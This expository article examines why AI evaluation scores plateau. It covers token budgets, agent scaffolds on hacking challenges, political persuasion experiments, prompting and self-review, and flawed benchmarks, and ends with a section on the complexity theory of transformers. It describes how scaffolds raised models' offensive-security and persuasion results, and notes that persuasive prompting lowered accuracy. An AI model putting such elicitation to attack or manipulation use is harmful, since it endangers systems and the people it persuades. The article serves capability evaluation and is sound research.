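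The 14-hour figure is uncertain because, as AISI has cautioned, its longer horizon estimates rely on only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more. A simulated network attack called The Last Ones also shows the effect of the token cap. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on such simulations, its performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit.

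A larger budget doesn't improve results on every security task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with BOTS v1, in which an agent investigates an attack by searching through records. Larger budgets raised scores on Cybench but made no meaningful difference on BOTS v1. There, the agent often used the extra budget for more searches after it had missed the key piece of evidence.

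### From 40% to 95% on school-level hacking

Some of the largest increases came from changing the scaffold. *InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 "capture the flag" challenges from a practice site for high-school students. In each challenge, the player solves a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, the flag.

GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 challenges in the first published test. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81, which suggested weak hacking ability. EnIGMA, a system with specially designed interactive tools, solved 72 of 100 in September. In December, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported solving 81 of 85 using only well-known techniques (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*).

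These four results don't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because the models and the sets of challenges differ. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 challenges, most of which needed web pages that no longer worked. Counting all 15 as failures would lower their score from 95% to 81%, which is still twice the original score. They did not rerun Gemini 1.0, so their work doesn't show how far DeepMind had underestimated it.

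Their tests of GPT-4o are more informative, because the model stayed the same:

| Set-up for GPT-4o | Attempts per challenge | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, up to 10 actions | 1 | 26 |
| Simple loop, up to 10 actions | 10 | 43 |
| Improved loop, up to 30 turns | 5 | 79 |

In the improved loop, the model wrote a thought before each action and made a plan partway through. It also had more software available and could see its full history. Extra attempts can't explain most of the gain, since the simple loop solved only 43 challenges even with ten. For comparison, replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1-preview in the simple loop, with one attempt, raised the score from 26 to 49. On this test, then, the better scaffold with more attempts was worth more than the better model. (The published score of 81 used both, with o1-preview writing the plans and GPT-4o doing the rest.)

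No single part of the scaffold was decisive. The best system still solved 78 challenges when Turtayev and colleagues removed the planning step, and 77 when they allowed it 10 turns instead of 30. Of the scaffold changes, removing a feature that made the model write its commands in a fixed format reduced the score most, to 73.

There are two reasons to discount the result somewhat. The team improved the agent over several weeks while testing it on the same challenges, and installed software that the model had tried to use. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Leaving out all nine would still give at least 72 of 76. Memorized answers are also unlikely to explain most of GPT-4o's gain, because the model had the same answers in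 memory when it scored 26.

High-school hacking puzzles are easy by professional standards, so a 95% score isn't evidence of a serious threat. The original 40% score was still a poor estimate of what people could get from models of that period on these puzzles.

### Project Naptime

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a collection of security tests. In some of them, a model received the source code of a faulty program and had to find an input that would make the program crash or misbehave. It had to reply with the input alone, without writing out any reasoning, running the program or trying again. Meta's researchers found that no model did very well and concluded that current models were not "likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense".

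Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard because human researchers form guesses and test them. In their scaffold, Naptime, the model could reason at length, look through the code, run Python and watch the program as it ran. Each attempt had up to 16 steps, and software checked whether it succeeded.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the "buffer overflow" tests in Meta's study. Glazunov and Brand got 0.02 with the original prompt and one attempt, and 0.20 with 20 attempts. In Naptime, the same model scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

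The "advanced memory corruption" tests better illustrate how several causes can add up. Glazunov and Brand found that many of these problems had an unintended easy solution, so they reran the tests without it.

| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Attempts | Original problems | Easy solution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 1 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt, more reliable crash detection | 1 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
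| Meta's prompt, more reliable crash detection | 20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 1 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 20 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The last column gives the fairest comparison. Better crash detection, which is a repair to the test, more than doubled the single-attempt score. Further attempts with Meta's prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.32 at ten attempts, and it was still 0.32 at twenty. A ceiling estimated from those attempts would have been close to 0.32, but the same model reached 0.55 in Naptime. The scaffold added 0.06 to the score with one attempt and 0.23 with twenty, so most of the gain depended on combining it with repeated attempts. Counting a task as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds is reasonable here, because an attacker can also see whether a program has crashed.

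Weaker models gained much less. On the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 in Naptime, both with 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand think small models have trouble using so many tools in sequence. But poor instructions also lowered some of their scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 in Naptime, and adding one sentence that explained the goal raised this to as much as 0.72.

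Meta's conclusion about real attacks may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought models needed substantial progress before they could make a difference to security researchers' daily work. In their experience, much of that work is deciding where to look in a large system, while every benchmark problem is a small program containing a known kind of fault.

### METR's smaller gain

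METR (2024) tried to measure how much an evaluator should add to a score to allow for later improvements. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, research questions and two hacking challenges. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents.

In a simple scaffold, GPT-4 straight from pretraining succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded on 30%. The difference comes from post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and work well as an assistant. This difference was about as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR then added tools, improved the prompts, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight actions at each step. Together, these changes raised the score only to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance.

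METR likely gained less than Palisade and Google (8 points versus 40 or more) in part because it started from a more capable setup. Its simplest scaffold already let the model run commands and react to the results, whereas Meta's test allowed a single reply. Yang and colleagues found something similar with SWE-agent, where a plain command-line loop gave just over half of the improvement. Palisade also developed its agent on the same tasks it reported results for, which METR avoided doing. Scaffolds can also lower performance. Two public ones that METR tried, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did worse than its simplest design.

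METR says its estimates could be wrong in either direction. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% may be too low and the gain from post-training too high. It had also selected tasks on which it expected its agents to differ. On the other hand, it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it had left many obvious techniques untried. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

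METR's agents had also plateaued by 500,000 tokens per task. Two years later, AISI's newest models were still improving at 100 times that budget, although on different tasks. METR's plateau was probably real for GPT-4 in those scaffolds, but it would have been a bad basis for setting a token limit in 2026.

The METR study is useful partly because it reported a small gain. A report that someone has beaten an old score shows that one test underestimated a model, but not how often tests do so. If evaluators had published 50 low scores and later work had overturned four, those four reports would look the same whether the other 46 scores were correct or nobody had tried to raise them. People also remember the overturned scores better. To estimate how often tests underestimate models, someone would have to choose a set of low scores without knowing which were likely to rise, and put the same extra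 effort into raising each one.

McFadyen and colleagues come closer to this by applying nearly the same procedure to seven benchmarks. Scores on some kept rising well past the usual budgets, while on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model plateaued within those budgets. Seven benchmarks chosen for their difficulty are too few to establish a general rate, and the experiment varied only a few simple techniques.

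### Persuasion by size, by training and by conversation

Persuasion is harder to test than hacking because the test must measure whether real people change their minds. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 models wrote messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues. The experiment had 25,982 participants and compared agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who had read a message and people who had read nothing.

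Persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in model size (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of size). The best models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. Claude 3 Opus, for example, did not significantly outperform a model with 7 billion parameters.

Hackenburg and colleagues expected an "imminent ceiling", which they put at roughly 12 points, partly because of these diminishing returns. Another reason was that larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherently and stuck to the topic, which the best models already did perfectly. The researchers limited the claim to single messages and noted that training for persuasion or holding a conversation might produce larger effects.

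A year later, they and others tested both ideas by having 19 models try to persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*).

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more pretraining compute | 1.6 |
| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
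| Newer post-training by OpenAI (GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
| Choosing among replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing among replies, companies' finished models | 0.6 |

At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this method, a model with 8 billion parameters was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method helped much less with models that companies had already trained heavily, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

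OpenAI's newer post-training raised persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in compute did, and outsiders don't know what it involved. Overall, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. In fact-checks, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate when its prompt asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts.

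The forecast of a ceiling for single messages may still have been correct. Conversation was more persuasive than a single message by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, which implies that single messages from each model moved people by about 7 points. GPT-4.5 is probably several times larger, so size seems to have helped little or not at all in that format, although the two figures come from different experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points in conversation. This is more than the 12 points estimated in 2024, but it doesn't contradict that estimate because it concerns a different country and method of persuasion. It would have been a mistake to treat a ceiling for 200-word messages as a limit on AI persuasion in general.

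In June 2026, some of the same researchers compared AI with 56 successful competitive debaters, four of them world champions (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for success. In text conversations with British participants, AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It was still 4.1 points ahead after the debaters had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place.

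The AI lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. This also suggests why the 2024 test, which used 200-word messages, left so little room for better models. Such a message is shorter than one of the AI's normal replies, and the AI wrote about 1,900 words over a whole conversation. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, their result doesn't show which mattered more.

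They also tested behaviour by letting people donate part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with conversations on an unrelated subject, conversations with AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, and conversations with professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

These experiments all used text conversations between strangers, with paid participants, and most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, there was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

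## Plateaus that held and plateaus caused by the test

Some techniques added nothing, and others worked on one generation of models but failed on the next. Some scores also stayed flat because the test rejected correct answers, a problem that no prompt, scaffold or training method could have fixed.

### Prompts that stopped helping

Step-by-step prompting tripled PaLM's score on grade-school maths in 2022, but it does much less for newer models. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond and asked each question 25 times per prompt. They told the model to answer directly without explanation in one prompt and to think step by step in another.

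| Model | Reasoning model | Change in average score with "think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4 points (not statistically significant) |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 points |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 points |

The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer for these small changes. The gains for ordinary models are larger than a normal user would see, because in the comparison Meincke and colleagues told the models not to write out any steps. Given no instruction about steps, many models wrote some out anyway. Developers seem to have trained them to do this, which makes asking for steps largely redundant.

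The instruction also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 tries fell by 17.2 percentage points. Even occasional errors lower this score a lot. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 78% chance of giving 25 correct answers in a row, but at 95% the chance falls to 28%.

An elaborate prompt may have helped GPT-4o but hurt GPT-5. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compares a plain request to think step by step with a longer prompt that calls the model a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbids it to use common sense. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o solved 97 with the longer prompt and 93 with the plain one. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 solved 94.0% with the longer prompt and 96.4% with the plain one. One problem describes Ben's iPhone as "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. The expected solution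 makes Ben's two years old, but GPT-5 with the longer prompt made it three.

This evidence is weak. A difference of four problems in 100 could easily be chance, though the 31-problem difference on GPT-5 probably isn't. GPT-5 scored 94.0% both with the rules and with no instructions, so the rules lowered its score only in comparison with the plain request. The paper also mistakenly names a version of GPT-5 dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released the model, and lists a correct answer among the plain request's failures. The result is at least plausible, since solved examples in the prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1's scores too.

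### Reviewing an answer without outside help

In 2023, several groups reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced gains in several of these studies to the experimental setup. They tested a procedure in which the model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again.

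Some earlier experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without using the correct answers this way.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviews stop once the answer is correct | Two reviews, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
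| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A model that is told which of its answers are wrong can raise its score a lot without being able to find its own mistakes. On CommonSenseQA, which offers five options per question, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% by revising the answers that the answer key marked wrong. Replacing each wrong answer with one of the remaining options at random, and doing this a second time where the answer was still wrong, would raise the score to 87.9%.

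Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to change a correct one to a wrong one than the reverse. Other wordings of the review prompt, tested on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, also lowered scores.

They found two more problems with the earlier claims. One was an unequal comparison. Letting three copies of a model debate for two rounds takes nine responses and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. The other was a poor first prompt. On a test of writing text under given constraints, having the model review its answer raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the review prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. With better instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before reviewing and 75.1% after.

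The limit seems to have been real for the models and prompts of 2023. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, later learned to check their work during training, so the finding doesn't carry over to them. Even ordinary models may have had more of the ability than Huang's experiments suggested. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output but correct errors from other sources. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training. One likely reason is that in several common datasets for fine-tuning ordinary models, the typical response contains no word that signals a correction.

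However, the experimenters added "Wait" only where they knew there was an error. A user doesn't know where the errors are, and GPT-3.5 changed many correct answers to wrong ones when asked to check them. The result shows that models can often correct a mistake when its location is known, which is easier than detecting whether there is one.

### Commercial scaffolds that added nothing

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did not beat METR's general-purpose scaffolds. One might have expected them to, because each company has tuned its coding product for its own models, and better scaffolds produced some of the largest gains on unchanged models. METR normally uses either ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, or Triframe, in which one call to the model gives advice, others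 propose actions and others rate them.

METR used a bootstrap to compare the scaffolds, redrawing the results at random many times and recalculating the time horizon each time. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, about what chance would give. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

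Claude Code's score was still rising when the runs ended, so the token limit may have been too low. METR raised it from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed. Some failures came from using products designed for conversation on tasks with no user present. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended its runs by offering further help. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them in a script that didn't print the results.

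The comparison can't rule out a moderate advantage. Time-horizon estimates have wide margins of error, METR describes its adaptation of the two products as rough, and it did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for Codex. METR doubts that this version would have more than doubled the horizon.

Scaffolds still matter on other tests. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A difference of that size might be too small to show up in METR's measurements. All four scaffolds that METR compared also have the basic loop that produced much of the earlier gain on SWE-bench.

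### Problems that nobody can solve

A test can also create a plateau of its own. Suppose that a share u of its problems has no acceptable solution, because the answer key is wrong or the scoring demands something that the question never mentions. If a model solves a share a of the sound problems, then

score = a × (1 − u)

A perfect model has a = 1 and scores 1 − u, so no legitimate technique can get past that level.

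In SWE-bench Verified, the ceiling appears to have been about 84%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems:

- In about 49, the tests insist on details that a correct repair doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working repair under any other name fails.
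- In about 26, the tests check for extra changes. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests cover three.
- About 7 have other faults.

If all 82 are unsolvable, u is 82/500, or 16.4%, and the ceiling is 83.6%. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like a slowdown. Dividing both scores by 0.836 gives the share of sound problems solved, which rose from 89.6% to 96.8%. On this assumption, the failure rate on sound problems fell by more than two-thirds while the published score rose by 6 points. The two forecasts for around the end of 2025, 87% and 88%, were above that ceiling, which a model could exceed only through luck or memorization.

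Memory did help, so 83.6% was not a strict limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and adding them raises the reachable score to 89.8%. One required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for, but the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the software's release notes. OpenAI concluded that material about the problems had been in the training data. All the leading models it examined could reproduce parts of some original repairs or problem descriptions. Some of the rise to 80.9% may also have come from memory, in which case the calculation above overstates the progress on sound problems.

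OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% figure may not hold for the other 362 problems. An audit of failures is also unlikely to find tests that accept incorrect code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but a later audit found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. If all these faults blocked correct solutions, the highest possible score would be about 70%, and GPT-5.4, which scored 57.7%, would have solved about 82% of the sound tasks. This limit would explain part of the apparent plateau between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmark.

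The service hosting a model can also lower its score. Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 companies that host it. The model scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some of them and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder. Causes of such differences include cut-off responses and lower token limits than advertised. An evaluator who used only one of the low-scoring hosts would probably have attributed the result to the model.

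### FrontierMath before and after its repair

A ceiling on FrontierMath shows how hard it can be to tell whether a limit comes from the model or the test. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 attempted 290 of the benchmark's problems 32 times each. It solved 29% of them with one attempt and 46% with 32. Each time the number of attempts doubled, the gain shrank, from 5.4 points to 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and finally 1.5, so Epoch AI estimated that more attempts would never bring GPT-5 to 50%. Epoch AI also ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

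Models had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once across all the runs Epoch AI had on file. ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 that no other system had, so a new tool helped more than repetition did. Epoch AI guessed that even with endless repeated runs, all these models together would solve less than 70% of the problems. It estimated that at most 10% of the problems were faulty, which would leave at least 20% that were sound but too hard for the models of the time.

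The share of faulty problems turned out to be much larger. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the new version released that June, Epoch AI's researchers corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

If a third of the 290 problems had fatal errors, about 97 were faulty, compared with the 29 that Epoch AI had allowed for. Faulty problems could therefore explain most of the plateau, but only if most of them were among the 125 that no model had solved. Some may not have been, since a model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. Running GPT-5 another 32 times on the corrected set would show how much of the plateau was due to the model's own limits.

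By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected version of these problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. This doesn't refute the 70% estimate, which covered only the models of October 2025. Correcting the test can explain only part of the rise from GPT-5's 29%. If a third of the old problems were unsolvable, GPT-5 had solved about 43% of the solvable ones and would have scored roughly the same on a corrected test of equal difficulty. Most of the remaining 44 points must come from better models and larger budgets.

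### How many tests are exhausted

Saturated benchmarks are common, though the exact number is uncertain. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study by Akhtar and colleagues, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this difference could be due to chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

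Forty of the 60 had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or test questions that had leaked into training data. These were saturated more often than the others, but they were also nearly two years older on average, so it's unclear from the study whether the faults caused the saturation or people had just had more time to find the faults.

The count of 29 depends heavily on the settings of the index. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the top three models instead of the top five, only 48.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they changed the weight given to test size, about a fifth did. The ranking of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed much less. It is fairly safe to say that many widely used tests no longer separate the best models, but not that the share is almost exactly half.

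### Why a list of episodes gives no rate

Researchers are more likely to have something to publish if they overcome a plateau than if they try and fail. Suppose researchers work on 100 plateaus and overcome 10. If they publish 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures, half of the 18 published results will be successes. Readers might conclude that a plateau has an even chance of being overcome, although the true rate was 10%.

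Some negative results are published, including Huang's and METR's, but both concern techniques that were already popular, which made their failure newsworthy. Few people would write up the failure of a prompt that nobody else had heard of.

Any count of lasting plateaus today is biased in the other direction, because it includes some that won't last. A plateau that has held for two years may still be overturned in the third. For example, a count made in 2023 would have included the plateau in self-correction, which was later overturned.

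After several well-publicised AI successes in mathematics, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* in advance, so the results include failures as well as successes. They took 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave each of five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Bloom chose the problems partly for their difficulty, so this rate doesn't apply to open problems in general.

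### Checks for the four causes

It makes sense to check the test first, because neither a new technique nor a larger budget can help if its problems are unsolvable. Evaluators should consider a limit in the model last, since an untried technique might still work.

| Cause of the flat curve | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Experts review the problems that every model fails | The scoring rejects correct solutions, or no correct solution exists |
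| Budget | Raise the limit on tokens, time or attempts several times over | The score rises, and fewer runs end at the limit |
| Technique | Change the prompt, scaffold or training method and keep the budget the same | The score rises at equal effort |
| Model | Try several strong techniques, then put another model into the same set-up | The techniques add little, but the other model scores higher |

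## Theory: why a limit can belong to the method

When a score stops rising, evaluators usually have to try other techniques to find out whether the current one is causing the plateau. For a few precisely defined tasks, a mathematical proof can show this instead. Computer scientists have shown that there is a limit to what language models can do when they must answer immediately, and that the same kind of model can exceed it by writing intermediate steps.

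### One pass through the network

Almost all of today's language models are transformers, which are neural networks with a fixed number of layers. To produce one token, the model passes its whole input through the layers once. In each layer, every position in the text can use the previous layer's results for itself and for earlier positions. A calculation that depends on another's result must happen in a later layer, so a model with four layers can do only about four rounds of calculation in a row. Each round can include an enormous amount of work, all done in parallel. A longer input increases the work in each round but not the number of rounds.

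Each token a model writes adds a whole pass, because the model reads the token back in before it produces the next one. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that writes T tokens runs T passes in sequence, and the written tokens carry the results from one pass to the next. Rows of dots did not help LaMDA in 2022 because the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so they carry no results forward.

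### Five cups and a long list of moves

Suppose a model is given a row of five cups and a list of moves that rearrange them. It has to give the final order.

- Start: A B C D E
- Swap the first two cups: B A C D E
- Move the last cup to the front: E B A C D
- Swap the second and fourth cups: E C A B D
- Reverse the first three cups: A C E B D

A model has to carry only the current order of the cups from step to step, and there are 120 possible orders. If it writes down the order after every move, each step requires only the last order and the next move, however long the list of moves is.

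The problem is hard to solve in parallel because the order of the moves matters. Doing the first two moves in reverse order gives A E B C D instead of E B A C D. If every move were "move the last cup to the front", only the number of moves would matter, and a transformer can count them in parallel.

A model that has to answer at once could still combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 moves and 20 for a million, so a model with many layers could in principle handle long lists. But the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers stays fixed, so this approach fails once the list is long enough.

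In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the same kind of problem. The models solved it with written steps, but without them they mostly scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing among five items.

He and colleagues measured how many moves a model can follow in a single pass. They used only the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. Without written steps, models with two layers could follow about 8 moves, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Models that wrote the result after every move were always right, even on the longest lists tested, which had 128 moves. When the researchers replaced these written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Writing down only some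 of the results did not help these small models either.

### How much each number of steps adds

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes according to the resources needed to solve them. Four classes matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Its gates can take any number of inputs and can check whether most of them are 1, which lets the circuit count.
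- NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate takes at most two inputs.
- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory, an amount that grows with the logarithm of the input length.
- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the number of written steps changes which problems a transformer can solve. The first row of the table comes from their earlier work.

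| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L |
| Proportional to n | At least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The cup problem falls under the third row because a machine with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can solve it. Checking whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets takes more steps, but a number proportional to n² is enough.

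A very short chain of steps adds little computing power. If a model writes ten tokens and each can be only 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible chains, and a parallel machine can try them all at once. Under somewhat different assumptions about how a transformer stores numbers, Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a logarithmic number of steps leaves it in the same complexity class. They also prove that with T steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can. At each step, the transformer computes one gate's output and writes it down for later steps to use.

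These proofs describe idealised models. Merrill and Sabharwal slightly modify the standard transformer to show what it can do with written steps. Li and colleagues allow a different set of weights for each input length, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every input.

The contrast between no steps and n steps also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which most experts expect to be true but nobody has proved. The cup problem is one of the hardest in NC¹, so if the two classes were the same, a circuit with a fixed number of layers could solve it for lists of any length. For the one-way streets, the claim that a logarithmic number of steps is too few depends on another unproved conjecture, that the problem needs more memory than L allows.

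One result from Li and colleagues doesn't depend on a conjecture. If a transformer stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, a single pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class like TC⁰ but without the gates that count. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s. In this setting, written steps let a transformer solve more problems.

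### Solvable in principle, but not learned

A proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal give this warning about their own results.

He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit with a fixed number of layers can reach, which is a theoretical limit rather than one fitted to scores. For one group of 60 operations, such a circuit can solve the problem at any length, so the ceiling is 100%. But the models they trained to answer without intermediate steps scored only 25% on lists of 128 operations. The models had learned the part of the problem that counting can solve and guessed the rest. The obstacle was the training, though someone who saw only the 25% score might have blamed the transformer design.

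Large models that write out their steps can also fall far short of what the theory allows. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, the problem with the 60 rearrangements, described in ordinary words as turning an object. With full reasoning, the model was right 62% of the time on lists of 4 moves and 29% on lists of 8. It never scored above 7.5% on longer lists.

They also tested how much four open reasoning models depend on their written steps in ordinary mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, replacing the reasoning with filler before the model answered lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest model kept the most accuracy, 33%, but the loss was about the same at every size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The result shows that these models rely on their steps, but nobody knows the theoretical ceiling for these problems, and a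 model with different training might solve more of them in one pass.

Steps can also make a task easier to learn. *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable* (Yang, Li and Wipf, 2025) studies learning from solved examples in a prompt. One of its tasks is sparse parity, where the input is a string of 0s and 1s and the answer depends on whether a few secret positions contain an odd or even number of 1s.

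They proved that a certain kind of learner can't do this from questions and answers alone, however many examples it sees, but can when the examples include suitable intermediate results. If the secret positions are 2, 5 and 9, for instance, an example might first give the parity of positions 2 and 5, then combine it with position 9, so that each step is simple. In their analysis, the hardest step determines how hard the whole task is to learn. In experiments with existing language models on two hard logical functions, suitable steps sometimes raised accuracy from almost random to almost perfect.

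The impossibility result applies to learners that, at each step, fit a weighted sum of fixed features of the input. More examples don't help these learners because one such sum can't represent the rule well enough. The limit comes from this way of learning rather than from the task, since an ordinary program could find the secret positions from a modest number of error-free examples by solving a set of equations.

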